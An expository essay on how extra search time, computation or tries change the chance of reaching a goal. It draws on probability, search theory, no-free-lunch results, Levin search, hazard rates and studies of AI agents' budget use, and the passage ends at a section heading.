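# Search Time and the Chance of Reaching a Goal

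## What it means for more time to raise the chance of success

Search time is the time, computation or attempts spent looking for something that meets a goal. Whether more of it raises the chance of success depends on what counts as success and what "more time" means. The common-sense view is that more time helps. A student with three hours for an exam should do no worse than a student with two, and a rescue team with a week should find more people than a team with a day. Arguments about advanced AI rely on the same idea. For example, a participant in the online discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* compared the power of stable goals to the advantage of having longer to pursue them.

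### A safe with a million codes

Suppose a safe opens with a single six-digit code that nobody knows, and a locksmith tries to open it. She is conducting a *search*, a process that tries or builds candidates in order to meet a goal. An algorithm or an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can search in the same sense. The *target* is the set of candidates that count as reaching the goal. In this case it contains one code. A request for a good short story has a far larger target because many different texts would satisfy it. The *budget* is how much the search may use, measured in hours, tries, computation or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

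A *verifier* is whatever checks whether a candidate meets the goal. The handle of the safe is a very good verifier because it turns only for the right code. But it gives no hints, since the door stays shut whether one digit is wrong or six are. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes the same problem as a needle in a haystack, a function that equals one at a single point and zero everywhere else, so the values at the wrong points give no clue to where the right one is.

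To do better than trying codes blindly, the locksmith needs a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal that she can use to rank candidates. If four buttons on the keypad look worn, she might start with codes that use those four digits. Wear is related to the right code, but the owner may have changed the code last year, in which case she will try the wrong codes first.

### Finding the answer and delivering it

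Let T be the number of tries until the search first hits the target, with T infinite if it never does. The *run-time distribution* is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the search has found a member of the target by budget t. If the locksmith tries the codes in random order and never repeats one, F(t) is t divided by a million: 10% after 100,000 tries, and certainty after all of them.

F(t) cannot fall as t grows. If s is a smaller time budget than t, every run that found the code by s has also found it by t, so F(s) ≤ F(t). This holds regardless of the locksmith's skill, but F(t) doesn't have to rise. If she enters 123456 over and over, F(t) stays the same after her first try. The inequality also applies only when she searches the same way under both budgets. If she would plan differently for a week than for a day, it doesn't establish which plan does better.

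For many purposes, finding the answer is useless unless the searcher still has it at the end. *Delivered success*, S(t), is the probability that the answer or outcome the searcher ends with at budget t meets the goal. It can differ from F(t). Suppose the safe is now in another city, and the locksmith must work from the owner's papers and phone in one code at the deadline, without being able to test it. By noon she has written down the right code. At two o'clock she finds a wedding anniversary, decides that it looks more likely, and crosses out the right code.

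Imagine a hundred locksmiths in her position. By noon 60 have the right code on their notepads. By three o'clock another 10 have arrived at it, but 20 of the original 60 have talked themselves out of it. F has gone up from 0.60 to 0.70, while S has dropped from 0.60 to 0.50. In general

S(t) = F(t) × K(t),

where K(t) is the share of successful finders who still hold a right answer at t. F(t) can't fall, but K(t) can, and if it falls fast enough it takes S(t) down with it.

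The problem disappears with a perfect verifier. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013) studies programs whose running time is random but which never return a wrong solution. For these programs, K(t) is always one and the two curves coincide. The same is true for the locksmith at the safe, who stops when the door opens. Lehre and Oliveto point out that most search heuristics cannot recognise the best solution when they reach it, so theorists state separately the condition that the search never loses it afterwards. They call this condition trivial to satisfy, because a program can keep a record of its best find. That holds where the program can compute the true value of each candidate. The locksmith with the papers can judge a code only by how plausible it looks, and relying on this proxy led her to cross out the right one.

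AI systems do the same thing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. The researchers cut off the working after each step and made the model answer immediately. On AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3 gave the right answer at some step on 91.7% of problems, but its final answer was right on only 58.3%. In the notation above, K was about 0.64. A model that answers after every step has many chances to guess correctly, so 91.7% probably overstates its ability somewhat. But luck should matter less here than on a multiple-choice test, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999.

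### Four things that "more time" can mean

More time can mean a longer deadline. If the locksmith has until Friday instead of Wednesday to phone, she can write to the owner's sister, wait for the reply and follow it up. She gets more contact with the outside world as well as more hours. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is often an allowance of tool calls, such as web searches. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets budgets in tool calls because a limit on calls restricts how much an agent can learn from outside more directly than a limit on the number of words it writes.

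More time can also mean more computation before acting. The locksmith stays at her desk with the same papers and thinks for longer before she picks up the phone. She gets no new evidence, so any gain has to come from better use of what she already has. For a language model, this means more tokens of reasoning before the answer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers pushed models to keep thinking. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average number of thinking tokens increased from 1,100 to 15,980. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other studies with the same rise and decline. Pushing a model past the point where it would have stopped is a harsher test than allowing it to continue, so these results don't show that a larger allowance does damage by itself.

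A third possibility is more tries in parallel. Ten locksmiths working for one hour put in as much labour as one working for ten hours. If each of the ten has a keypad and they divide the million codes among them, they get through the list in a tenth of the time, but if they forget to divide it, they duplicate one another's work. If they work on the papers instead, they will produce up to ten different codes, and somebody has to choose which one to phone in. A lone locksmith doesn't face that choice and can use what she learned in her first hour in the later ones, though she also has nine more hours in which to change her mind.

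In the fourth meaning, the task itself takes longer, but the searcher gets no extra time. If the safe has a seven-digit code instead, the locksmith faces ten million candidates. With the same budget of 100,000 tries, her chance drops from 10% to 1%.

This confusion is easy to make because a well-known measure of AI progress relates success to task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the measure. It plots a model's success rate against the time a skilled person needs for each task, and defines the model's *time horizon* as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, so a model that completes half of hour-long tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of ten to fifteen minutes. Toby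 Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that an agent has a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute of human work in the task, as if each further step were another chance to go wrong. Ord specifies that these minutes measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs.

So a falling horizon curve is not evidence that an agent does worse when it has more time to work on a given problem, or even direct evidence of what happens during a single task. Zhao (2026) observes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data never include the same task at two lengths. To read the curve as the history of a single attempt, we have to assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, and horizon data cannot test that assumption.

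### Time allowed and time spent

A searcher may stop before her time budget runs out. Suppose the locksmith has a budget b but gives up, or feels satisfied, at time τ. Her chance of having found the code is then P(T ≤ min(b, τ)), so extending the budget beyond τ does not raise that chance.

Liu and colleagues measured this gap on an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that answered hard questions by searching the web. When they raised its budget from 30 calls per tool to 100, the average number of searches rose only from 13.77 to 14.24. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. The agent was stopping because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When they showed it a running count of its remaining calls, accuracy at the larger budget rose to 14.6%.

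*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports a similar plateau for an agent that answers questions from a network of linked facts. Accuracy rose steeply as the limit went from 10 tool calls to 30, then levelled off. The 10-call limit cut the agent off on 118 of the 258 questions in the larger set, and the 30-call limit on only 11. With 30 calls allowed, the agent took about 13 turns per question and had little use for more. Success can therefore stop rising with budget for at least two reasons. The search may have nothing left to gain, or the searcher may have quit too soon. The web-search agent improved when it could see its remaining budget, which suggests that quitting too soon was part of its problem.

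Agents can stop too early or continue too long. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes 60 runs in which agents tried to turn a language model's abilities into a cheap reusable program. Twenty-one runs reached the budget limit before the agent was ready to stop, and some agents did substantially better once the researchers lifted the limit. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the job complete early in the run. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents kept working on tasks they were unlikely to finish, and estimated that stopping early would save 28–64% of the tokens in failed attempts.

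Time spent searching may not change the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. Users also cannot always control how much a model thinks. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* describes a thinking budget as a target and notes that the model may stop well short of it. Claude models numbered 4.7 and later do not accept fixed thinking budgets. Instead, the user sets a general level of effort, and the model determines how much to think.

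### Whether, how fast and towards what limit

The claim that more time helps combines three separate questions: whether the chance of success rises with the budget at all, how fast it rises, and what level it approaches if the search continues indefinitely. F(t) rises or stays flat as the budget grows. Whether S(t) does the same depends on whether the searcher can keep a good answer after finding it.

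Speed matters when a search has a deadline, but the average run time is a poor guide to the chance of finishing in time. Hoos and Stützle give the example of a program that takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and ask how long it must run to have a 99% chance of finding a solution. If we know only the mean, we need to allow 10,000 seconds to guarantee that chance. If we also know the standard deviation, 1,100 seconds is enough. If we know that the run times follow an exponential distribution, as they found for several modern search methods, the answer is 460 seconds.

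The chance of success can level off well below one, however long the search runs. Hoos and Stützle call a search *complete* if it is sure to find a solution, when one exists, within some fixed time. The locksmith's search is complete if she works through all million codes. If she picks codes at random and allows repeats, no number of tries guarantees success, but her chance approaches one as she keeps trying. Hoos and Stützle call such a search *approximately complete*. They call a search *essentially incomplete* if its chance levels off below one.

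Suppose that three owners in ten use a date as their code and the rest never do. A locksmith who tries only dates will have tried them all after about 36,500 codes, and her chance of success then stays at 30%. At that point, a colleague who tries all the codes in random order has a chance of under 4%, but his chance reaches 30% at 300,000 tries and 100% by a million. The better method depends on how many tries the client will pay for.

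## Blind search as the baseline, and what lets a search beat it

Blind search is a series of independent random tries. It makes a good baseline because anyone who can produce and check candidates can do it, and because its whole run-time distribution depends on one number, the chance p that a single try hits the target. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (Doerr, 2019) gives p for a searcher who picks uniformly from a finite set as the size of the target divided by the size of the set. If 10,000 of a safe's million codes opened it, p would be 0.01.

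### Independent tries

One try misses with probability 1 − p. Since the tries are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.01 this gives:

| Tries so far | Chance of success | Added by the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 0.50 points |
| 100 | 63% | 0.37 points |
| 200 | 87% | 0.13 points |
| 459 | 99% | 0.01 points |

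The first hundred tries raise the chance of success by 63 percentage points, and the second hundred add only 23. Doubling the number of tries squares the chance of failure, which here falls from 0.366 after 100 tries to 0.134 after 200.

Later tries add less to F only because the searcher has probably succeeded before reaching them. After 200 misses, her next try still has a 1% chance of success. Her *hazard rate*, the chance of success in the next moment given that she has not yet succeeded, is constant, so she would neither gain nor lose by starting over. This is not true of searches that can get stuck.

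A blind searcher always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p she is then back where she started, so the mean wait m satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. For p = 0.01 that is 100 tries. Half of all runs finish within 69 tries, but a few very long ones pull the mean up. When p is small, the chance F(n) of success within n tries is close to 1 − e^(−np), so a searcher who stops after 1/p tries at most has about a 63% chance of success, however hard the problem.

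The chance of failure depends only on the total number of tries. Ten searchers who make ten tries each have a 0.99^100 chance of all failing, the same as one searcher who makes a hundred. Working separately doesn't reduce their chance of success, because a blind searcher doesn't use earlier results.

This equality holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose ten locksmiths learned from the same teacher, who wrongly ruled out every working code for half of all safes. They will all fail on those safes, and adding more locksmiths from the same school cannot raise the success rate above 50%. The formula also applies only to a single value of p, so it does not describe an average over tasks of different difficulty.

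### Trying nothing twice

The safe from earlier has one right code in a million. A locksmith who picks codes at random and forgets them has a 63% chance of opening it within a million tries. If she crosses off each code as she goes, F rises in a straight line to 1 at the millionth try. Her hazard rate climbs because each miss leaves fewer codes that could be right.

How much does the crossing off save? Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the mean wait for a search that never repeats itself as (N + 1)/(k + 1), where N is the number of candidates and k the number in the target. With one right code that is about 500,000 tries, against a million for the forgetful locksmith. With 10,000 right codes it is 99.99 against 100. So keeping a list at best halves the mean wait, and it makes almost no difference unless she can get through a good part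 of the space. (The straight line is also peculiar to a target of one. With two right codes, half the list already gives her a 75% chance.)

### Searching an area

During the Second World War the US Navy wanted to know how likely a patrol was to find a submarine or a ship in a given stretch of sea. The mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked on the problem for the Navy, derived

P = 1 − exp(−WL/A).

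Here P is the probability of detection, A is the area that contains the target, and L is the length of the searcher's path through it. W is the effective sweep width, the width of the strip in which a perfect sensor would detect as many objects as the real sensor does.

This is the law of independent tries again, with stretches of path in place of tries. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives it by cutting the path into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so it finds the target with probability WL/(nA). All n pieces miss with probability (1 − WL/(nA))^n, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows. Koopman had to assume that the target sits still and is equally likely to be anywhere in A, that pieces of the path lie independently of one another if they are not too close together, and that the searcher always detects the target within W/2 on either side of her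 path and never beyond it.

When WL equals A, an aircraft has flown just far enough to sweep the whole area once. On a random path, its chance of finding the target is 63%, because it covers some places more than once and others not at all. If it flies evenly spaced parallel tracks with a perfect sensor, the chance is 100%.

Real sensors gain less from an orderly search than a perfect sensor does. In the same case, the U.S. Coast Guard calculates a 75% chance of detection for a sensor that detects half the objects in a strip twice as wide, and 68% for one that detects a quarter of the objects in a strip four times as wide. The second figure is not much better than random search. Planners have long used a model of eyesight in which the chance of spotting an object in a single moment falls with the cube of its distance, and this model gives 79%. The differences look larger in flying time. To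 reach 79%, a perfect sensor on parallel tracks has to sweep 0.79 times the area, a sensor that fits the eyesight model 1.0 times, and a random search 1.56 times.

The assumption that the pieces of path are independent is the weakest of the three. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, pointed out that letting n grow without limit requires independence between pieces that are arbitrarily close together, which a craft could achieve only by jumping from place to place. He replaced the jumps with a continuous random wander along a line. Because a wandering searcher keeps going back over ground she has just covered, the mean time to detection grew roughly with the square of the line's length. Doubling the length therefore roughly quadrupled the mean time, whereas under Koopman's formula it would only double.

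Independence is easier to defend for repeated looks. In *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, Koopman (1956) treated an observer's separate glimpses as essentially independent trials. But an observer would miss a lifeboat hidden behind a wave on several glimpses in a row, so those glimpses would not be independent.

The U.S. Coast Guard treats the random curve as the minimum an organised search should achieve. It also says that crews often fly patterns designed for a stationary object when the object is drifting. The pattern relative to the survivors can then differ greatly from the one on the chart, and the chance of success can drop sharply.

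### The probability a searcher computes

The chance a searcher calculates can also differ from her true chance because of the probabilities she assigns to her map. A planner usually divides the sea into cells, gives each cell a probability of containing the target, and allocates effort to keep the overall detection probability as high as possible at every moment. In *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (first posted in 2023), Hong (2025) points out that this overall probability depends on the planner's judgement, while the true detection probability depends only on how much effort goes to the place where the target is.

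Hong adapts a two-cell example from a textbook that shows the gap between a planner's computed chance of detection and the true chance. Spending y units of effort in the cell that holds the target finds it with probability 1 − e^(−y). The planner gives the first cell a 2/3 probability of holding the target and has two units to spend. Her best plan puts about 1.35 units in the first cell and 0.65 in the second, and she computes a 65% chance of detection. The true chance is 74% if the target is in the first cell and 48% if it is in the second, and her 65% is the average of these, weighted by the probabilities she gave the cells.

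Hong proves that, under mild conditions, some other map would have led to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment. But the planner can't tell which map that is, because she doesn't know where the target is. In the example, shifting effort so that the first cell gets 1.69 units raises the true chance of detection from 74% to 82% if the target is there, but lowers it from 48% to 26% if the target is in the other cell. In a follow-up, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) accepts that nobody can find a plan that maximises the true probability at every moment, since it would have to put all its effort on the target's actual location from the start.

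The serious error is to leave the right place off the map. The search then puts no effort there, so the true probability of finding the target stays at zero while the computed one rises towards 100%. Hong cites the initial model in the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 as an example. More time can make up for a map that includes the right place but gives it too low a probability. Hong proves that the true probability then also tends to one as the search goes on, provided that effort is unlimited and enough effort in any one place makes detection certain.

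### What feedback can do

A search can beat blind search by using a good map or by learning from failed tries. Suppose a safe has 20 switches, each up or down, and opens for only one setting. There are 2^20 settings, so a blind searcher needs about a million tries on average. If a display shows how many switches are right, the searcher can instead flip switches at random, one at a time, and flip a switch back if the number falls.

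Doerr gives the exact distribution of the run time for this method. When i switches are wrong, each flip has an i/20 chance of correcting one, so the next improvement takes 20/i flips on average. The display lets her correct the switches one at a time instead of having to find the whole setting at once, so if she starts with ten wrong, she needs 20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1, or about 59 flips on average.

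If the display is dead, she can do no better than try the settings without repeats. If someone has wired it backwards, so that it counts the switches that are set wrongly, her method leads her away from the right setting. Her method helped because she assumed correctly how the display relates to the lock, and for every display where that assumption helps, we can imagine another where it hurts.

### No free lunch

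Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, turned this observation into a theorem. They considered a finite set of candidates, each with a score from a finite set of possible scores. A problem f is any assignment of scores to candidates. A search method a picks a new candidate on the basis of the candidates and scores it has seen so far. Let d be the sequence of scores it obtains in its first m tries. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

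Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible problem f. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, then, every method has the same chance of producing any given run of scores. A method that climbs towards high scores finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than a method that heads for low scores.

Picking a problem at random from all possible problems is the same as rolling a die for each candidate to decide its score. The rolls are independent, so the searcher can't use one candidate's score to predict its neighbours' scores, and no way of choosing the next candidate improves the odds of a high score.

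Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tries, so a method that revisits old candidates can still be worse than one that doesn't. They also leave computing time out of the comparison. Their theorem doesn't cover methods that use the inner structure of a problem, such as branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates after examining part of a solution.

More tries still help under the theorem. Any search that avoids repeats eventually finds the target, with the mean wait of (N + 1)/(k + 1) given earlier. The theorem rules out only a method with a shorter mean wait when averaged over all problems.

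The usual reply is that the problems people face aren't all equally likely. Igel and Toussaint showed that all methods perform equally if and only if shuffling a problem's scores among the candidates always gives an equally likely problem. Almost any real structure breaks this condition. Suppose that a slight change to one ingredient can never turn the best-tasting recipe into the worst. Some shufflings would put the best and worst recipes side by side, so those shuffled problems can't occur, and the theorem no longer applies.

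This reply is correct, but people sometimes read too much into it. Once the condition fails, some methods do better than others by some measure. Igel and Toussaint describe this gain as the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". But we don't yet know which methods do better or by how much.

In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) examined how much a very general assumption would help a search. They object that equal weighting amounts to a strong belief in disorder, because almost all possible assignments of scores are random noise that no short program can generate. They suggest assuming instead that some unknown computer program generated the scores. A problem f then gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple problems count for more, but the weighting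 doesn't favour any particular kind of simplicity.

Under this weighting some methods beat others, but Everitt and colleagues also prove, under weak assumptions, that no computable method does much better than random search. The needle in a haystack helps explain how both can be true. A short program can describe it by giving the needle's position, but examining the hay doesn't help a searcher find the needle. So simplicity alone is not enough to make search easy. The locksmith with the display did well because of a much more specific fact, that the count rose whenever she corrected a switch.

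### How many problems suit a method

The no-free-lunch theorem is about averages, and a method could in principle reach a given average by doing slightly better than chance on most problems and very badly on a few. In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) asks how many problems a method can do well on. In his framework a problem has three parts: the space of candidates, the target, and an information resource, which is whatever gives the searcher clues. He measures performance by the average probability that a single try hits the target, which is p for blind search. His first theorem is that, among all pairings of targets of a given size with information resources, a method can reach an average probability of at least q on a share no greater than p/q.

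The proof uses the fact that, whatever the clues are, a locksmith's tries divide a total probability of one among the million codes. At most 100 codes can therefore have a probability of at least 1% each. That is 100 in a million, or p/q with p = 0.000001 and q = 0.01. Better technique lets her choose which codes to favour, but it can't raise the number with at least 1% above 100.

We can extend this to a search limited to n tries. The chance of at least one hit is no more than the expected number of hits, nq. So a method with a chance s of success must have a q of at least s/n, and by Montañez's theorem it can achieve this on at most a fraction np/s of the problems. With a thousand tries at the safe, a locksmith can have an even chance of success for at most 0.2% of the possible codes. This upper limit grows in proportion to the number of tries.

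Montañez expresses the improvement over blind search in bits. *Active information*, a measure he takes from William Dembski and Robert Marks, is

log₂(q/p).

If the worn buttons on the keypad raise the locksmith's chance per try from one in a million to one in ten thousand, she has log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Her search is then equivalent to a blind one in a space a hundred times smaller. If the clues mislead her, the figure is negative. From the theorem above, a method can have b bits or more of active information on at most a share 2^(−b) of problems, so ten bits are available on fewer than one in a thousand. (Optimisation power also uses bits, but it scores the outcome an agent reaches and not its chance per try.)

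If the chance of success on each try, q, stays constant, the chance of succeeding within n tries depends on the product nq. One bit of active information doubles q, so it helps the searcher as much as doubling her number of tries. The 6.6 bits from the worn buttons cut the tries she needs for an even chance of success from about 693,000 to about 6,900.

These theorems are open to the same reply as the no free lunch theorems. Montañez gives equal weight to every pairing of clues with targets, including the misleading ones, so the clues are worthless on average by construction. Good matches between a method and a problem are rare among all logical possibilities, but this doesn't establish that they are rare among the problems people meet. Wear on a keypad, for example, is a useful clue to the code because keys wear where people press them.

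Montañez has a further theorem for the case where the clues do bear on the target:

q ≤ (I + D + 1)/log₂(1/p).

I is the mutual information between clues and target, the average number of bits the clues reveal about the target. D measures how predictable the target is before any clues arrive. It is zero when all targets are equally likely and grows if, for example, most owners choose dates. The 1 allows for luck. The denominator is the number of bits a searcher needs to locate the target with no prior information, about 20 for the safe.

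Suppose all codes are equally likely and the owner's papers carry five bits about the right one. The locksmith's q can then be at most about 30%. How close she gets to that limit depends on the form the information takes. If the papers contain the complete code in one case out of four and nothing useful otherwise, they carry 20 bits a quarter of the time, or five on average, and her first try succeeds 25% of the time. If they always narrow the field to one code in 32, they also carry five bits, but she still has 31,250 codes to go through and her first try is almost certain to fail. A searcher who uses her clues badly will also fall well short of the theorem's limit.

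### Which candidate to try first

Clues usually leave a searcher with several candidates, some more likely to be right than others and some slower to test. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability, proposed dividing each candidate's testing time by its probability of being right, then trying the candidates in order from the lowest result to the highest.

Suppose the locksmith thinks there is a 5% chance that the code is the owner's birthday, which takes one minute to test, and a 60% chance that the owner never changed the manufacturer's code, which she can get only by driving for two hours. Dividing time by probability gives 1/0.05 = 20 minutes for the birthday and 120/0.6 = 200 minutes for the manufacturer's code, so she should test the birthday first, even though it is much less likely to be right. That order takes one minute, plus another 120 with probability 0.95,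 for an average of 115 minutes. The other order takes 120.4 minutes on average.

The same comparison proves the rule in general. If two neighbouring candidates have costs c₁ and c₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂, putting the first one ahead saves c₂ whenever the first is right, or p₁c₂ on average. Putting the second ahead saves p₂c₁ on average. The first order is therefore better when p₁c₂ > p₂c₁, which is equivalent to c₁/p₁ < c₂/p₂. Any list that breaks the rule has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the expected cost.

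The rule minimises expected cost, but it doesn't always give the best chance of success by a deadline. If the locksmith has exactly 120 minutes, testing the birthday first leaves too little time for the drive, so her chance of success is 5%. Driving off immediately would give her a 60% chance. This conflict disappears when a searcher can divide her effort as finely as she likes and each place yields less the longer she searches it. The plans that Hong studies meet these conditions. Each unit of effort goes where it adds most to the computed probability, so the same plan is best for every deadline, according to the planner's own map.

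To use Solomonoff's rule, a searcher must know in advance how long each candidate takes to test. For computer programs this is often impossible, because there is no general way to determine whether a program will ever stop. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that works without knowing the running times. The searcher wants a program that produces a correct answer, and has a verifier to recognise one. She runs all programs side by side in rounds. In round k, a program that is ℓ bits long gets 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves its share. If no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 2^k steps per round.

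Suppose some program of length ℓ would find and check an answer in t steps. It gets enough time in the first round k where 2^(k−ℓ) is at least t. All the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps in total, not counting the overhead of switching between programs. Apart from the factor of 4, this is Solomonoff's ratio again, since a running time of t divided by a probability of 2^(−ℓ) is 2^ℓ × t.

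The searcher doesn't need to know which program will work, or even that a good one exists. If a fast method exists for a whole family of problems, Levin search is slower than that method by a constant factor, because 2^ℓ is the same for large problems as for small ones.

The difficulty is the size of the constant, which is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program, or only about a dozen characters of text. Doubling the search time lets the search reach programs just one bit longer with the same running time. Knowledge of the problem helps far more than extra time. If the searcher switches to a programming language whose built-in routines suit her problem, and the program she needs becomes 30 bits shorter, the search time falls by a factor of a billion.

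## Search that stalls, gets trapped or needs restarting

A blind searcher who has failed all morning is as likely to succeed in the next hour as she was in the first. In most searches, the chance of success changes over time. Someone looking for her keys in a small flat is more likely to find them in the next room after each empty one, while someone following a false lead may have no chance until she drops it. To judge what another hour is worth, we need to know how the hazard rate changes during the search.

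### The hazard rate

For a search made up of separate tries, the hazard rate at try n is

h(n) = P(T = n | T ≥ n) = (F(n) − F(n−1)) / (1 − F(n−1)).

A searcher who fails n times must fail at each try in turn, so the hazard rates determine F:

1 − F(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

When time runs continuously, h(t) is F′(t)/(1 − F(t)), and the same reasoning gives

F(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)),

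where H(t) is the total hazard up to time t. So F approaches 1 if H grows without limit, and levels off below 1 if H doesn't.

With a constant hazard rate, as in blind search, another hour is always worth the same, and run times follow an exponential distribution.

When the hazard rate rises, each try is worth more than the last because it is more likely to succeed. Suppose a locksmith has ten keys, one of which fits, and sets aside each key that fails. Her chance of success is 1/10 with the first key and 1/2 with the ninth if the first eight fail, so she should not give up after eight keys if the first was worth trying.

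A falling hazard rate has the opposite effect, and how fast it falls affects whether F(n) still approaches 1. If the chance of success in hour n is 1/(n+1), it starts at 50% and drops to 1% by hour 99. F(n) is then 1 − 1/(n+1), which still approaches 1. If the chance is 1/(n+1)², it starts at 25% and F(n) levels off at 50%, so half of all searches never succeed even though every hour has some chance of success.

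A hazard rate can also appear to fall even when no search is slowing down. Suppose a locksmith is equally likely to get an easy safe, which she has a 50% chance of opening in any hour, or a hard one, which she has a 1% chance of opening in any hour. In the first hour her chance is 25.5%. After ten hours of failure she almost certainly has a hard safe, and her chance in the next hour is just over 1%. But the hazard rate for each safe is constant, so she would gain nothing by starting again on the same one. To find out whether a search slows down, we have to run it many times on the same problem.

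### Run times on a single problem

Hoos and Stützle (1999), in *Towards a Characterisation of the Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms*, did this for satisfiability, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that a logical formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", that must all be true. The program they studied most, Walksat, starts with random settings. At each step it picks a failing clause at random and flips one of its variables. If it can flip one without breaking any other clause, it does. Otherwise, it sometimes flips one of the clause's variables at random and sometimes flips the one that breaks the fewest other clauses.

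Hoos and Stützle ran Walksat 1,000 times on each of many formulas with 100 variables and 430 clauses, near the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas are hardest. On the hardest of these, with a median of 61,082 steps, the run times fitted an exponential distribution, so the hazard rate was roughly constant. The run times on the easiest, with a median of 132 steps, didn't fit that distribution. Hoos and Stützle suspect the reason is that Walksat needs some time to climb from its random start to reasonably good settings, and has no chance of success until then. This initial climb matters less in a long run. Only 26 of 100 formulas with 200 variables passed their statistical test for an exponential distribution at the usual level, but almost all the formulas with long median run times did.

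The program uses a lot of feedback, so it is odd that its run times follow the same pattern as those of blind search. Hoos and Stützle suggest that it may in effect be sampling at random from a much smaller space. On the hardest formula, the median corresponds to a mean of about 88,000 steps, the same as for a blind search in which one candidate in 88,000 is right. The formula's 100 variables have about 10^30 possible settings. *A Mixture-Model for the Behaviour of SLS Algorithms for SAT*, a later paper, calls the deeper reasons for this regularity "essentially unknown".

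Other programs show a similar pattern after a slow start. *Unweighted Stochastic Local Search can be Effective for Random CSP Benchmarks* (Rosin, 2014) compared two programs on a hard puzzle with 100 variables. ULSA, which keeps almost no record of its past, reached a constant hazard rate very soon after starting. NuMVC, which adjusts a set of weights as it searches, made slow progress at first, perhaps because the weights had yet to adapt to the puzzle. ULSA was 320 times faster on average on this puzzle.

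Run times don't always follow an exponential distribution. Arbelaez, Truchet and Codognet (2013), in *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction*, ran two newer satisfiability programs 500 times on each formula. For random formulas in the hardest range, a log-normal distribution fitted the run times better than an exponential one. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the run time follows a bell curve, and the hazard rate rises at first and later falls. Run times for some other formulas fitted an exponential distribution that begins after a delay.

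Such a delay limits the benefit of parallel runs. If the hazard rate is constant from the start, 100 independent copies of a program find a solution 100 times as fast on average. But if every run must get through the same opening phase, extra copies can't shorten that phase. On one formula whose run times fitted the delayed exponential well, the program Sparrow took 1,726 seconds on average and at least 19 seconds in every run. If 19 seconds is the true minimum, no number of copies could make the search more than about 91 times as fast.

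### Heavy tails

Carla Gomes and Bart Selman found a very different pattern in programs that search systematically. They had the programs complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. A systematic program fills in one cell at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. If one of its early choices was wrong, it may have to rule out an enormous number of ways to fill the remaining cells before it changes that choice. With luckier early choices, it may solve the same square almost immediately.

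*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) reports the finding that the run times follow a power law, so the chance that a run lasts longer than t is roughly proportional to 1/t^α for some positive number α. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, which means that this chance falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

If the chance that a run lasts longer than t seconds is 1/t, for t of at least one, then half of all runs finish within two seconds, but one in a thousand takes more than a quarter of an hour and one in a million takes more than eleven days. The mean run time is infinite. The average of a sample tends to keep growing as more runs are added, because rare, extremely long runs keep raising it.

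The hazard rate after t seconds is 1/t per second, so a run that has already lasted 10,000 seconds has about a 0.01% chance of finishing in the next second. Doubling the running time halves the chance of failure, whereas in blind search it squares that chance. To reduce the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01%, this program must run a hundred times as long, compared with twice as long for blind search.

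Hoos and Stützle found no such tails in the local search programs they tested. The programs that Gomes and Selman studied had these tails despite being complete, which means they eventually find a solution if one exists. So a guarantee of success doesn't protect a program from extremely long runs.

### When a fresh start helps

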